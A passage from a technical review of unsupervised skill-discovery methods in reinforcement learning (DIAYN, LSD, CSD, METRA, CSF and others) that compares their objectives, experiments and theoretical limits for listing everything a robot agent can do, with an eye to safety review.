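The formula isn't strictly a distance, since going from x to y and then to z can be "shorter" than going straight from x to z. Park and colleagues prove that this does no harm, because imposing the constraint with any non-negative function has the same effect as imposing it with a proper distance that never exceeds that function.

With CSD, the arm learned to push the object in many directions, although nobody specified that the object mattered. An inventory should contain this kind of unplanned behaviour, and changing the distance measure was enough to add it.

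CSD also keeps a useful part of the invariance that LSD gave up, because its distances do not depend on the units of measurement. Recording the object's position in millimetres scales the departure and the usual variation by the same factor, so the distance stays the same. Mutual information has this property too, but it does not distinguish a longer walk from a change of units. CSD does, because it measures length relative to what the agent usually does.

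### Distance in time steps

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) defines the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps an agent needs to get from one to the other. This works for camera images, where LSD's distance makes little sense. A change in lighting can alter every pixel without the robot moving, and views from opposite ends of a corridor may look nearly the same.

The theory starts from another way of writing mutual information, as a comparison of two distributions. In p(s,z), every state comes with the code that produced it. In p(s)p(z), someone has shuffled the codes. Mutual information compares them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes no account of how far apart the states are. METRA uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. After several simplifications,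 this gives

maximise E[Σ (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t))ᵀz], subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for all states one step apart

In METRA's learned space, each step adds at most 1 to the distance between two states, so states whose shortest connecting route takes k steps can be at most k apart. Walking in circles doesn't help the agent, because only the shortest route counts. That route must also go around walls, so a point just behind a long wall may be forty steps away. In the mazes of Campos and colleagues, by contrast, agents got stuck because their reward measured straight-line distance.

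All three methods use the same reward, (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, and differ in what limits φ.

| Method | Limit on movement in the learned space | Behaviour it favours |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | Change in the recorded state | Large changes in position, angle or speed |
| CSD | How unusual a change is for the current skills | Changes the agent seldom produces |
| METRA | Smallest number of steps between the states | Journeys that take a long time even by the shortest route |

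Park and colleagues tested METRA on the ant and half cheetah, using the robots' recorded states, and on a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen, using images of 64 × 64 pixels. They compared it with 11 other methods, in most cases over eight runs. DIAYN, DADS and CIC, which adds an exploration bonus, left large parts of the space unexplored even on the ant and cheetah. LSD learned to travel with both bodies but failed with images. Only METRA learned from images to make the four-legged robot and the humanoid walk in different directions. The researchers didn't run DADS on images because predicting whole frames took too much computation.

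They also tried five methods that only explore and learn no skills. The four they ran on the ant produced chaotic movement and failed to cover the floor, even when the researchers counted every place the agent had visited during training. The ant has 29 state dimensions, so an agent that seeks new states can keep finding new combinations of joint angles while staying in the same spot. This is a problem for the view that skill discovery only lacks exploration, because an agent also needs some reason to prefer a new place to a new pose.

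The comparison favours METRA in one respect, because coverage for the four walking bodies means how much of the floor the skills reach, and a method that rewards long journeys will do well on that measure. A set of fifty useful hand signals would score close to zero. The kitchen is a fairer test, since its score is the number of six set tasks that the skills complete, and METRA also did best there among the skill-discovery methods. The image experiments also needed some human help, in that the floors were coloured so that the robots could work out where they were. On a plain floor, φ might not have detected the same journeys.

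METRA doesn't aim for a complete list. Park and colleagues compare it to principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises data by the few directions in which the data vary most. With two-number codes, the ant's list covers running in every direction and leaves out most leg positions. Park and colleagues write that when the codes have limited capacity, the choice of distance decides which behaviours the agent learns first. That's a sensible design for a robot that has to reach goals, but a safety reviewer would want to know about the lower-priority behaviours.

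### The reply from mutual information

*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) defends mutual information skill learning (MISL), even though METRA's success seemed to show that mutual information was the wrong objective. The paper argues that most of METRA can be explained without the Wasserstein distance.

In theory, METRA limits every step to a length of 1 in the learned space. The program uses one penalty weight for all steps, which only keeps the average squared length at 1. After training METRA on the ant for 20 million steps, Zheng and colleagues measured this average at 0.9884, with individual steps spread widely around it. Some steps therefore break the limit, and the learned space need not respect distances in time as the theory requires.

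Their next argument concerns how φ learns. Write v for the step in the learned space, φ(s′) − φ(s). A standard lower bound on the mutual information between codes and transitions is

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[vᵀz] − E[log E exp(vᵀz′)]

where z is the code in use and z′ is a code drawn at random. The first term pulls each step towards its own code, and the second pushes it away from the others. For codes spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the second term is close to ‖v‖²/2d when v is short. METRA's penalty is also a multiple of ‖v‖², so the two methods train φ in nearly the same way. When Zheng and colleagues replaced METRA's training rule for φ with this bound, the ant covered as much ground as before.

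METRA, however, rewards the policy with the first term alone, vᵀz. A reward based on the full bound would also subtract the second term, which makes a large difference for long steps. The table shows both rewards for a two-number code of length 1 and a step in exactly the right direction. The full-bound reward is in nats.

| Length of the step in the learned space | First term only (METRA) | Full mutual-information bound |
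|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.06 |

A step ten times as long gets ten times the reward from METRA and less than three times the reward from the full bound. Zheng and colleagues call the subtracted part an anti-exploration term and describe METRA's reward as mutual information plus an exploration bonus. They also show that this reward is a lower bound on an information bottleneck, which is a difference between two information measures. But for short steps, the bonus is roughly proportional to the square of the step's length, so it can equally be called a reward for distance.

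The paper's own method, Contrastive Successor Features (CSF), trains φ with the bound directly and keeps METRA's reward for the policy. To estimate future reward, CSF predicts the total future movement in the learned space as a vector, then takes its dot product with the code to get the total reward for that code. Most methods instead train a network to predict the total reward directly as a single number.

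Zheng and colleagues compared CSF with METRA, DIAYN, DADS, CIC and one other method on six environments, with ten runs each. CSF performed about as well as METRA overall. The two covered similar amounts of ground on the half cheetah and the humanoid. When the task was to reach goals without further training, METRA did slightly better on the humanoid, and all the methods did about equally well on the cheetah. When a second policy chose the skills for a new task, CSF and METRA again performed best, with similar results.

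CSF failed to discover skills on the ant when the anti-exploration term was put back into the policy's reward. This is the clearest experiment against plain mutual information as a reward, and it comes from a paper that defends the mutual-information framework. CSF also depended on comparing steps and codes by the product vᵀz. Its performance collapsed with each of three other comparisons that could be used in the same kind of bound. If the information measure by itself explained CSF's success, at least one of these alternatives would probably have worked, although a bound that is hard to train can fail for other reasons.

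The reply shows that METRA's reward can be interpreted in terms of information, and that a simpler program can match its results, but it doesn't show that being distinguishable is enough. How a method is labeled now seems to matter little in practice. For example, *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) lists CSF beside METRA as a distance-based method, although Zheng and colleagues present CSF as a mutual-information method.

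An agent can also cover a lot of ground without having many distinguishable skills. CSF covers ground well, yet Levy and colleagues measured barely more than one effective skill for it. Their bound may have been loose for CSF, but a distance-based reward provides no skill count to compare with theirs, because it is measured in metres or steps, and 13 metres can't be converted into a number of skills.

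### Comparing two runs of the same skill

In *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid static skills while keeping a mutual information objective. They attribute static skills to the small number of codes, which limits the mutual information to H(Z) however many states the skills cover.

Their method, BeCL, runs each skill twice, takes a state from each run, and maximises the mutual information between the two states:

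I(S⁽¹⁾;S⁽²⁾) = I(S;Z) + I(S⁽¹⁾;S⁽²⁾|Z)

The equation assumes that the two states contain the same information about the code. Yang and colleagues argue that the first term reaches its limit H(Z) early in training, and that the second then keeps growing as the two runs become more alike. If the runs match perfectly, the objective equals the entropy of the states, so the agent would have to visit more states to increase it.

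The problem with this argument is that if the two runs are independent, an observer who knows the code learns nothing more about one run by seeing the other. The second term is then zero, and the objective has the same limit as before. With eight skills that limit is 3 bits, which both the eight poses and the eight walks reach. The second term can be positive only if the runs share something besides the code, such as a random starting point, which has nothing to do with what the agent can do.

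Yang and colleagues nevertheless report varied, far-reaching skills in mazes and competitive results on later tasks. To estimate the objective, they use a network that maps states to points on a sphere. Training pulls together points from the same skill and pushes apart points from different skills. They prove that, with enough samples, this also increases the entropy of the points, which spreads them over the sphere. This arrangement of states may explain BeCL's results, even though the information measure itself still doesn't distinguish a pose from a walk.

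### Small movements with large consequences

These methods treat static skills as failures because skills that only hold a pose help little with learning later tasks. But an inventory is meant to list what an agent can do, and that includes poses. For example, the rude gesture that Achiam and colleagues found on the simulated hand is a pose, and a developer would want it on the list. A reward for distance scores that gesture lower than a wide swing of the same fingers.

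A robot standing beside a wall switch can press it by moving a finger two centimetres, which takes five time steps, or it can walk ten metres, which takes 200.

A plain mutual information objective rewards pressing the switch as much as any other recognisable outcome, though that outcome may still be missing from the list if the codes run out or the robot never tries it.

LSD gives the finger movement a length of 0.02 metres. How much pressing the switch counts beyond that depends on how the state represents it. If the switch's position appears as an unscaled 0 or 1, pressing it counts as much as walking one metre. If the state doesn't include the switch, pressing it adds nothing.

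METRA rewards a skill according to how many steps apart the states it moves between are, so a five-step change counts for much less than a 200-step one. If the switch opens a gate to a long corridor, a skill that presses it and walks to the far end can earn a high reward. Setting off an alarm in another building would still count as only five steps of change. METRA can therefore find switches that let the robot travel further, but it gives little weight to consequences unrelated to travel.

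CSD is the most promising of the three here because pressing the switch is rare at first, so CSD assigns it a large distance and thus a large reward. But the robot has to press the switch by chance before it can earn that reward, and the reward shrinks as presses become common. The closest available evidence is the table-top experiment, in which CSD learned to push the object that LSD and DIAYN had ignored. Pushing an object is a large and visible change, so the result may not hold for a switch.

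METRA also undervalues changes that can't be undone. Its learned space is symmetric, so the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, but the time needed to go each way often differs. Knocking a glass off a table may take five steps, and no number of steps will put it back together. Park and colleagues acknowledge that METRA uses the smaller of the two step counts, which here is five. They suggest using an asymmetric distance but leave it to later work. This hardly matters for a robot on an open floor, but irreversible changes are among the first things a reviewer would look for.

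Under all three methods, the rewards for the separate steps add up to φ(s_T) − φ(s₀), apart from a small effect of discounting. A movement that returns to its starting point, such as a wave, a hop or a full lap, therefore earns almost nothing in total. In the LSD experiments, the ant's learned space had almost no correlation with its leg joints, because the legs swing back and forth as it walks. The objective thus barely distinguishes between two gaits that take the ant to the same place.

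Rewarding distance can even reduce the number of separate outcomes on the list. Imagine a robot where two narrow corridors cross, one running 100 metres each way to the east and west, the other 13 metres each way to the north and south. Its eight codes are the compass directions, and φ is its position. Under the code for north-east, walking to the north end earns 9 and walking to the east end earns 71, so the robot goes east. Six of the eight codes take it to the east or west end, which leaves four destinations in all. Maximising mutual information would have favoured eight different places along the corridors. Park and colleagues note that LSD's skills depend on the shape of the region the agent can reach, and this is an extreme example.

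Both kinds of method have trouble with more complicated bodies. In the 2026 study, METRA and CSF failed on the simulated dog and fish, as did DIAYN and CIC. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* reports that when METRA was used on a humanoid with 69 action dimensions, far more than the usual test robots have, the arms, legs, torso and head moved independently, with no pattern a person would recognise. The paper's explanation is that the number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of joints, while only a small fraction of them mean anything to people. Its own method returns to DIAYN's reward, but first uses recordings of walking, running and punching to fix what the codes stand for.

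## The view that someone must say which differences matter

In 2018, Achiam and colleagues had already tried VALOR, their method for recognising skills from the changes over a whole episode, on a humanoid they called "toddler", which has 35 controls and a state of 335 numbers. VALOR had worked on simpler simulated bodies. The toddler eventually learned 40 behaviours that the discriminator could tell apart, but none was a natural crawl or walk, and they described the behaviours as "extremely unnatural".

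They blamed the objective. People have strong expectations about how a body should move, but in a complex enough system the movements that meet those expectations are "a set of measure zero" among all possible ones, so a behaviour picked at random would have no chance of being one of them. This is a slight exaggeration, since a natural walk can vary a little, but the share is certainly tiny. If walking required each of the toddler's 35 controls to be within a particular tenth of its range, only one combination in 10³⁵ would work, even for a single moment. Mutual information does not favour such combinations over others that are equally easy to recognise.

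The toddler is weak evidence for the argument because training went badly in any case, and the agent often struggled to learn more than a handful of behaviours. Better evidence came seven years later from the humanoid with 69 controls on which METRA failed. DIAYN produced no meaningful movement on it either, according to *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, so neither a newer learning algorithm nor a reward for distance was enough. However, Achiam and colleagues' simulated robot hand, which has 20 controls, learned to point and pinch with no human guidance. The need for guidance therefore seems to grow with the complexity of the body.

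Achiam and colleagues concluded that the discriminator should separate behaviours in a way that matches human intuition. Researchers have since tried many ways to supply a prior, or built-in assumption, about which differences matter.

### Choosing what the discriminator receives

The simplest way to add a prior is to leave some measurements out of the discriminator's input. If it receives only a robot's position, as in some of the DADS experiments with the ant, skills earn a reward for differing only when they take the robot to different places. This practice is common. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2024) compares its method with four earlier ones and leaves the robot's readings of its own body out of the objective for all five, to encourage "more meaningful explorations".

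Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, measured how much the choice of input to the discriminator matters. They trained 100 skills for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, and varied only that input. They then ran every skill for 20 seconds in simulation, divided the range of each measurement into 50 intervals and calculated the share of intervals that the skills reached.

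| What the discriminator receives | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Linear and angular velocity | 42.9% |
| The same, plus the direction of gravity relative to the body | 49.6% |
| All 33 measurements, including joint positions and speeds | 22.2% |
| Three separate discriminators, for velocities, gravity and joints | 58.7% |

With all 33 measurements in one discriminator, the reward rose fastest, but in most of the skills the agent stood still in different poses. The coverage score makes this result look somewhat worse than it was, because it counts only velocities and the direction of gravity. A hundred different poses would score close to zero on velocity. Leaving joint angles out of the score is also a decision about which differences matter.

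The version with three discriminators averages their rewards:

r = ⅓ Σ log qᵢ(z|sᵢ) − log p(z)

Here sᵢ is the part of the state that discriminator i receives. Suppose the robot stands level in 100 different poses. The discriminator for the joints can recognise every pose, which scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, but the other two can only guess, so they score 0. The average is 2.21 bits. A single discriminator that received everything would give the same poses the full 6.64 bits. With three discriminators, the robot must also vary its speed or tilt to score more than a third of the maximum.

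Cui and colleagues also ran the skills on a real A1, which depended on further choices. Their reward subtracts penalties for vertical movement, rolling and pitching, collisions, high torque and jerky control. The penalty for vertical speed is twice its square. At 1.5 metres per second, enough for a jump of about 11 centimetres, the penalty is 4.5 per step, while the reward for a perfectly recognisable skill is at most 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100). The penalty at takeoff therefore cancels almost the whole reward for that step. Such penalties protect the robot, but they also make jumps, rolls and collisions, all of which a reviewer would want to know about, less likely to appear among its skills.

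### Giving each part of the world its own code

Hu and colleagues' own method, DUSDi, assumes that the state comes divided into factors, such as a car's speed, steering and headlights. A single DIAYN code may change all three at once, which makes it hard to describe. DUSDi splits the code into components, one for each factor, and maximises

Σ [I(Sⁱ;Zⁱ) − λ I(S^¬i;Zⁱ)]

where Sⁱ is factor i, Zⁱ is its component of the code, and S^¬i is the rest of the state. The first term is large when the component controls its own factor. The second is a penalty for affecting anything else, with a weight λ of 0.1. Suppose the headlight component has two settings. If it switches the lights and does nothing else, it contributes 1 bit. If the car also swerves whenever the lights come on, it contributes 0.9 bits. Hu and colleagues keep λ below 1 because an agent can sometimes change one factor only by way of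 another, for instance when it needs a tool.

This makes the list much shorter. With three factors and five settings for each, 15 entries describe 125 combined skills, provided that each component affects only its own factor. Hu and colleagues checked this with a standard score on which 1 is perfect separation. In a simple 2D shooting game, DUSDi scored 0.864, and a version of DIAYN with the same divided code scored 0.016. With a simulated household robot, the scores were 0.833 and 0.017. On a related score for how much the codes reveal about the state, DUSDi scored 0.897 in the shooting game and DIAYN scored 0.821, so DIAYN's codes were nearly as informative, but nobody could have described them one component at a time.

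Side effects can still escape the penalty because, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, their second discriminator gives only a lower bound on side effects, and a guarantee would need an upper bound. The description "switches the headlights" may therefore be incomplete even when the penalty measured in training is almost zero.

A division into factors also leaves out the interactions between them. *SkiLD* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot with a hammer and a nail. A method that learns to control each object separately may move both to many places without ever hitting the nail with the hammer. SkiLD therefore defines skills by the interactions they cause, meaning moments when one factor's change depends on another factor.

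*SkiLD* starts from the premise that no set of skills can cover every state of a household full of objects. Twenty objects with ten possible positions each have 10²⁰ arrangements, so any method has to leave out nearly all of them. A method that seeks only diversity tends to keep the states that are easy to reach, in which the robot moves its own arm. In their presentation of the work, Wang and colleagues also complain that the skills from earlier methods "are not semantically meaningful". An interaction can be meaningless too, but "the hammer hits the nail" is easier to understand than a region of joint angles.

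Some priors concern the robot's body instead of the objects around it. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) extends DUSDi by letting each factor have its own kind of objective, so position could use a distance reward while posture uses mutual information. It also builds in the body's symmetry and weights the factors to balance variety against safety. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* makes symmetry its main assumption. The simulated ant looks the same after a quarter turn, so a skill for walking north implies matching skills for the other three directions. One description can then cover all four.

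Real bodies are rarely so regular. D'Kitty, for instance, ended up with a different gait for each of two directions. Someone who assumed that the two directions mirrored each other would have left this difference off the list.

### Words, recordings and labels

*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model to judge which differences matter. A user writes a prompt, the model describes the agent's states in words, and training favours skills whose descriptions differ in meaning. For example, "the cube is at the left edge of the table" and "the cube is near the left edge" mean much the same, even if the two positions are many millimetres apart, while "the cube is on the floor" means something else.

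With simulated robot arms, the method produced more diverse skills than five earlier methods. People can also call up the skills in plain language, so it comes closer than DIAYN or METRA to an inventory that a person can read. But a difference missing from the descriptions has no effect on training. If the prompt is about where the cube is, a skill that grips it gently and one that grips it hard enough to crack it will probably count as the same.

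Recordings of movement are a more detailed prior. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* uses 20 of them, showing people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. Before the agent takes its first action, a network μ learns to map all the states in one recording to the same point on a sphere and states from different recordings to different points. These points then serve as skill codes. The reward is the same as DIAYN's, which in this setting becomes

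r(s,z) = C + κ μ(s)ᵀz

where C and κ are constants. It is largest when the humanoid's state resembles the recording that z stands for. In part of the training, the program uses the recordings' own points as codes, so the agent learns to imitate them. In the rest, it picks random points on the sphere, and the agent learns movements related to the recorded ones.

The recordings contain only one sidestep, to the right, but the agent learned to sidestep in many directions. It also learned to punch at other targets from recordings of punches at one fixed target. The researchers also tested codes close to those of the recordings and scored how far the resulting movements departed from the recorded style. For CALM, an imitation method, using these nearby codes instead of the exact ones raised the score about elevenfold for walking, to 15.5, and nearly doubled it for running, to 26.7. The scores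 of *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* stayed about the same.

These skills are new, but each is a variant of something in the recordings. The researchers left combinations such as punching while walking to future work. They also ended a training episode whenever the humanoid fell, so the skills probably don't include ways of falling.

An earlier experiment shows more exactly how recordings limit what an agent can find. In *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions*, Li, Blaes and colleagues (2022) recorded six gaits of Solo 8, a four-legged robot: crawl, walk, trot, leap, wave and stilt. They cut the recordings into clips of eight steps and removed the labels. One network rewarded the robot for moving like the clips, and a skill discriminator rewarded it for moving in a way that showed which skill code it had been given. Without the second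 reward, every code produced the same movement. With both rewards and six codes, each code produced a different gait, and the skills also worked on the real robot.

With more or fewer than six codes, some codes produced blends of the recorded gaits. Li and colleagues picture the six gaits as the corners of a shape. The imitation reward keeps the skills inside the shape and the discriminator's reward pushes them apart, so the skills occupy the corners first and then the space between them. A gait outside the shape earns less imitation reward, so the robot is unlikely to learn it, even if it is physically capable of it.

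People can also judge the behaviour while the agent is training. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, the agent first explores without guidance. A person then watches short clips and labels each one with a type of behaviour, such as running, or as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels, and the agent earns an extra reward when its behaviour fits the category assigned to its code.

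The same researchers' methods from 2023 and 2025 asked people to choose which of the behaviours they compared they preferred. Another earlier method had the user set safety constraints before training. Comparisons become inefficient as the number of kinds of behaviour grows, because any given pair of clips is less likely to contain information about a particular kind. The researchers tested this with an agent that had to reach between 2 and 16 target sectors of a circular room. The preference-based version got markedly worse once there were four or more sectors, while the label-based version covered the sectors more evenly.

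Their experiments also show how much a relevance filter can remove. For each robot, the researchers defined the relevant behaviours as four benchmark tasks and used a program to imitate a human labeller. When the program picked clips at random, 15 per cent of the four-legged robot's clips were relevant, and 2 per cent of the hopper's. The method trains the agent to avoid the behaviour in the other 98 per cent of the hopper's clips. Much of that behaviour was probably thrashing about, but any clip that didn't match one of the four tasks counted as irrelevant.

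The judgements also vary. In the navigation test, the researchers supplied 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes, and these disagreed with the simulated labels 30 per cent of the time. The researchers say a key limitation of their method is that it learns only skills that people find meaningful, but add that this is desirable when the aim is aligned behaviour.

### Readability against surprise

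These priors make a list easier to read and remove many trivial entries. The central objection is that they also restrict the list to kinds of behaviour that somebody anticipated. This hardly matters for building a robot that can do useful tasks, but it matters a great deal for finding behaviour nobody planned, because whoever chooses the prior will overlook much the same things as whoever would otherwise write the tests. If the hide-and-seek researchers had supplied recordings or categories before box riding appeared, they would probably have left it out.

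Defenders of priors can reply that every list of skills depends on one. VALOR's discriminator ignores poses because of what Achiam and colleagues call a prior "that agents should move". Distance-based methods also reflect a view of what robots are for, since Park and colleagues introduced LSD partly because older methods did not favour "task-relevant behaviors such as diverse locomotion primitives". Even without such a prior, someone has to choose the sensors, and pushing a box counts as a skill only if the sensors register the box.

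If no list of skills is neutral, it is better to write the prior down so that a reviewer can read it, work out what it excludes and run the method again with a different one. Cui and colleagues did something like this when they trained the same robot with four different inputs. Someone who saw only the skills from the velocity version would learn little about the poses the robot can hold, and comparing the inputs would show why.

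The reply doesn't make all priors equally suitable for an inventory, because some leave far more open than others. The broad prior "objects should interact" doesn't specify which objects, how or to what end. A recording of a sidestep, used as a prior, fixes nearly everything except the direction. The table shows how each prior would apply to box riding if someone had used it on the seekers in hide-and-seek.

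| Prior | What an entry would look like | Could box riding appear? |
|---|---|---|
| The discriminator receives only the seeker's position | "Goes to this place" | Only as one more way of getting there |
| One code component per object | "Moves the box" | As a side effect of moving the seeker, with a small penalty |
| Objects should interact | "The seeker moves the box" | Yes, but ordinary pushing fits the same entry |
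| Descriptions in language | A sentence | If the descriptions mention that the seeker is on top of the box |
| Recorded movements | "A variant of walking" | Hardly, unless a recording comes close |
| Human labels | A named category | If it occurs in a clip and the person gives it a name |

The interaction prior does fairly well on both counts. Twenty objects form 190 pairs, few enough for a person to read, and nobody has to guess in advance which pairs will matter. But it filters out trivial entries poorly, since nudging a box by a millimetre is also an interaction, and a single pair may cover several very different behaviours. It would also miss the rude gesture that the simulated hand learned, which involves no object. Symmetry is broader still and rules out hardly any behaviour, but an entry that covers four directions is no easier to understand than an entry for one.

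Narrow priors give the most readable entries. Anyone can understand "sidesteps to the left" and check it by watching. Narrow priors also make unexpected skills less likely, but this loss is harder to measure. These experiments score coverage, style or success on later tasks, and none of those scores rises when a skill surprises its designers.

Human labels are hard to place on this scale, because the person can decide after seeing the behaviour. In the 2026 test with real labels, the interface had a button for adding a new category, up to a set maximum, so someone who saw a seeker riding a box could have added a category for it. The method makes this less likely, however, because it uses the predicted labels to choose clips that probably belong to a known category. This raised the share of relevant clips above half for every robot, which saves effort when the aim is useful skills.

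Someone compiling an inventory could reverse the rule and look first at the clips that the predictor can't classify. At the pace of the human test, one person could review about 1,200 clips an hour. The clips in that test were still images of a path, though, and videos of a robot would take longer.

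## Whether a finite set of skills can be complete

Every prior leaves some behaviour off the list, but a method that maximises the mutual information between skill codes and states will usually produce an incomplete list even with no prior and perfect training. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves this for worlds with a finite number of states. The proof treats each policy as a point in space, which gives "complete" an exact meaning.

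### Policies as points

A policy's state occupancy is the share of its time that it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less:

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pₜ(s)

Pₜ(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

In this example, the robot starts in a doorway between room A and room B, and these are the only three states. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first step counts for a tenth of the total weight and all later steps together count for nine tenths.

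| Policy | Doorway | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the doorway | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to A and stay there | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Go to B and stay there | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Each row gives the coordinates of a point. If the robot tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose between A and B, its occupancy is (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), halfway between the last two points. Any mixture of achievable occupancies can be achieved this way. A single policy that picks its actions at random in the right proportions has the same occupancy, so the coin isn't necessary. The achievable points therefore fill a solid shape with flat sides, called a polytope. In this example it is a triangle, with the three policies in the table at its corners.

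If a reward depends only on the state, a policy's expected reward (scaled by 1 − γ) is Σ ρ(s) r(s). If the reward is 1 in room A and 0 elsewhere, the three policies earn 0, 0.9 and 0. Because this sum is linear in ρ, a mixture never earns more than the best policy in it, so for every reward some corner does at least as well as any other point. Every corner is also the best point for some reward.

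A list with one policy at each corner would therefore contain a best policy for every reward of this kind, and mixing its entries would reproduce every achievable occupancy. Eysenbach and colleagues call the search for the smallest such list the vertex discovery problem. This is a demanding standard for an inventory but a sensible one, because if a reviewer is worried about some state, the list would include the policy that keeps the agent there as much as possible.

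### Why the number of skills is limited

Mutual information is the average distance between each skill's occupancy and the average occupancy of all the skills:

I(S;Z) = E[D_KL(ρ(s|z) ‖ ρ(s))]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ρ(s) is the average over skills, weighted by how often the program draws each one. Maximising mutual information means choosing policies as far as possible from their average.

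Every skill therefore lies at a corner. Any other point is a mixture of corners, and a mixture is always closer to the average than its furthest corner is. Replacing the mixture with those corners would increase the mutual information.

All the skills in use must also be equally far from the average. If one were further away than the rest, drawing it more often would raise the mutual information and pull the average towards it until the distances were equal. Policies closer to the average than this are never drawn. In the doorway example, the best solution draws "stay in the doorway" 35 per cent of the time and each of the other two skills 32 per cent, and all three are 1.26 bits from the average.

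Equal distances limit how many skills there can be. Three points on a sheet of paper fix a circle, and a fourth point lies on that circle only by coincidence. In a world with S states, the average occupancy consists of S numbers that add up to 1, so S − 1 of them are free. The common distance is one more unknown, which makes S in all. Each skill adds an equation that sets its distance from the average equal to the common distance. More than S equations in S unknowns generally have no solution, so there are at most S distinct skills. Eysenbach and colleagues have to assume that extra corners don't happen to lie on the same "circle", as measured by this divergence.

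The number of corners can be far larger. Each corner contains a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. With A actions to choose from in each of S states, there are Aˢ deterministic policies.

| States | Actions | Corners, at most | Distinct skills, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,048,576 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | about 1.1 trillion | 20 |

With 10 states and 4 actions, the skills could cover as few as one corner in 105,000.

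The number of corners can also be much smaller than this limit. If the robot can stay or move at each step, it has three choices in the doorway and two in each room, which gives twelve deterministic policies. These produce only three corners, because the choice a policy makes for room B has no effect if the robot never goes there. Maximizing mutual information finds all three, so the doorway list is complete. Eysenbach and colleagues give an example at the other extreme, in which every deterministic policy has its own corner. Even then, many corners may differ only in what the agent does in a state it rarely visits, and a reviewer might not mind missing most of them.

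The limit of S skills has little direct effect on a real robot, which has vastly more distinguishable states than the 64 or 100 codes used in a typical experiment. But the number of possible corners still grows exponentially with the number of states, while the number of skills grows at most in proportion, so adding codes can't be relied on to close the gap.

### Three states, two skills

A list can fall short of even this limit. Eysenbach and colleagues show a world with three states where maximising mutual information produces only two distinct skills. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example of this kind. The agent has three actions, and each leads to the three states with fixed probabilities, whatever the agent's current state. If we ignore the starting state, the corners are the policies that always take the same action.

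| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Distance from the average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Always action 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| Always action 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The best solution draws each of the first two policies half the time, so the average is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and the mutual information is 0.37 bits. The third policy is much closer to that average than the first two are, so it gets a probability of zero. Drawing it one time in ten, and the other two equally often, would lower the mutual information to 0.34 bits.

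A reader of the resulting list would conclude that this agent can spend at most a fifth of its time in state 1, when it can spend two fifths. If state 1 is the dangerous one, the list is missing the entry the reviewer most needed. Better exploration wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the program knows every policy.

### What the entries are worth

The theory guarantees that every skill on the list is the best policy for some reward, but this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Standing in the doorway is the best policy for a reward of 1 in the doorway, and holding a pose is the best policy for a reward given only for that exact pose. The geometry does not exclude such static skills, and Dave and Rueckert write in *Skill Disentanglement in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* that mutual-information methods often produce them.

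Once the distinct skills have run out, a new code can only duplicate one of them or lower the mutual information. Duplicates can appear even earlier if the probability of drawing each code is fixed. Yang and colleagues describe a world with three states and five corners, four of which are equally far from the average. A program that draws four codes equally often, as DIAYN does, reaches the maximum by putting two codes at one of these four corners and two at another. This leaves the other two empty, although there are enough codes for all four.

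The same analysis also has a positive result. Suppose an agent starts from some occupancy, an adversary picks the reward, and the agent then adapts. Its cost is the reward it still misses compared with the best policy, plus the divergence between its new occupancy and its old one. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the starting point with the smallest worst-case cost is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information. The reason is an older theorem from information theory:

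max I(S;Z) = min over ρ of max over policies π of D_KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ)

The right-hand side is like placing a fire station to minimize the longest drive to any house. The houses are the corners, including those that get no skill, and the best site is the average occupancy. An agent can start from this average by drawing a skill at random and running it.

The divergence is infinite if a policy visits a state that the average never visits, but the maximum mutual information is finite. So at the true maximum, with enough codes, the skills together visit every reachable state, though they don't include every way to spend time in those states. If the hide-and-seek researchers had included the positions of agents and boxes in the state, some skill on a perfect list would have put a seeker on top of a moving box, though perhaps only briefly, on the way to something else. The ten skills that failed to leave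 the first room of a maze don't contradict this, because ten codes were too few for the theorem to apply.

The theorem about adaptation is less useful in practice because it assumes that the agent can move directly to a new occupancy without exploring to find which actions produce it. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic.

### What the proof assumes

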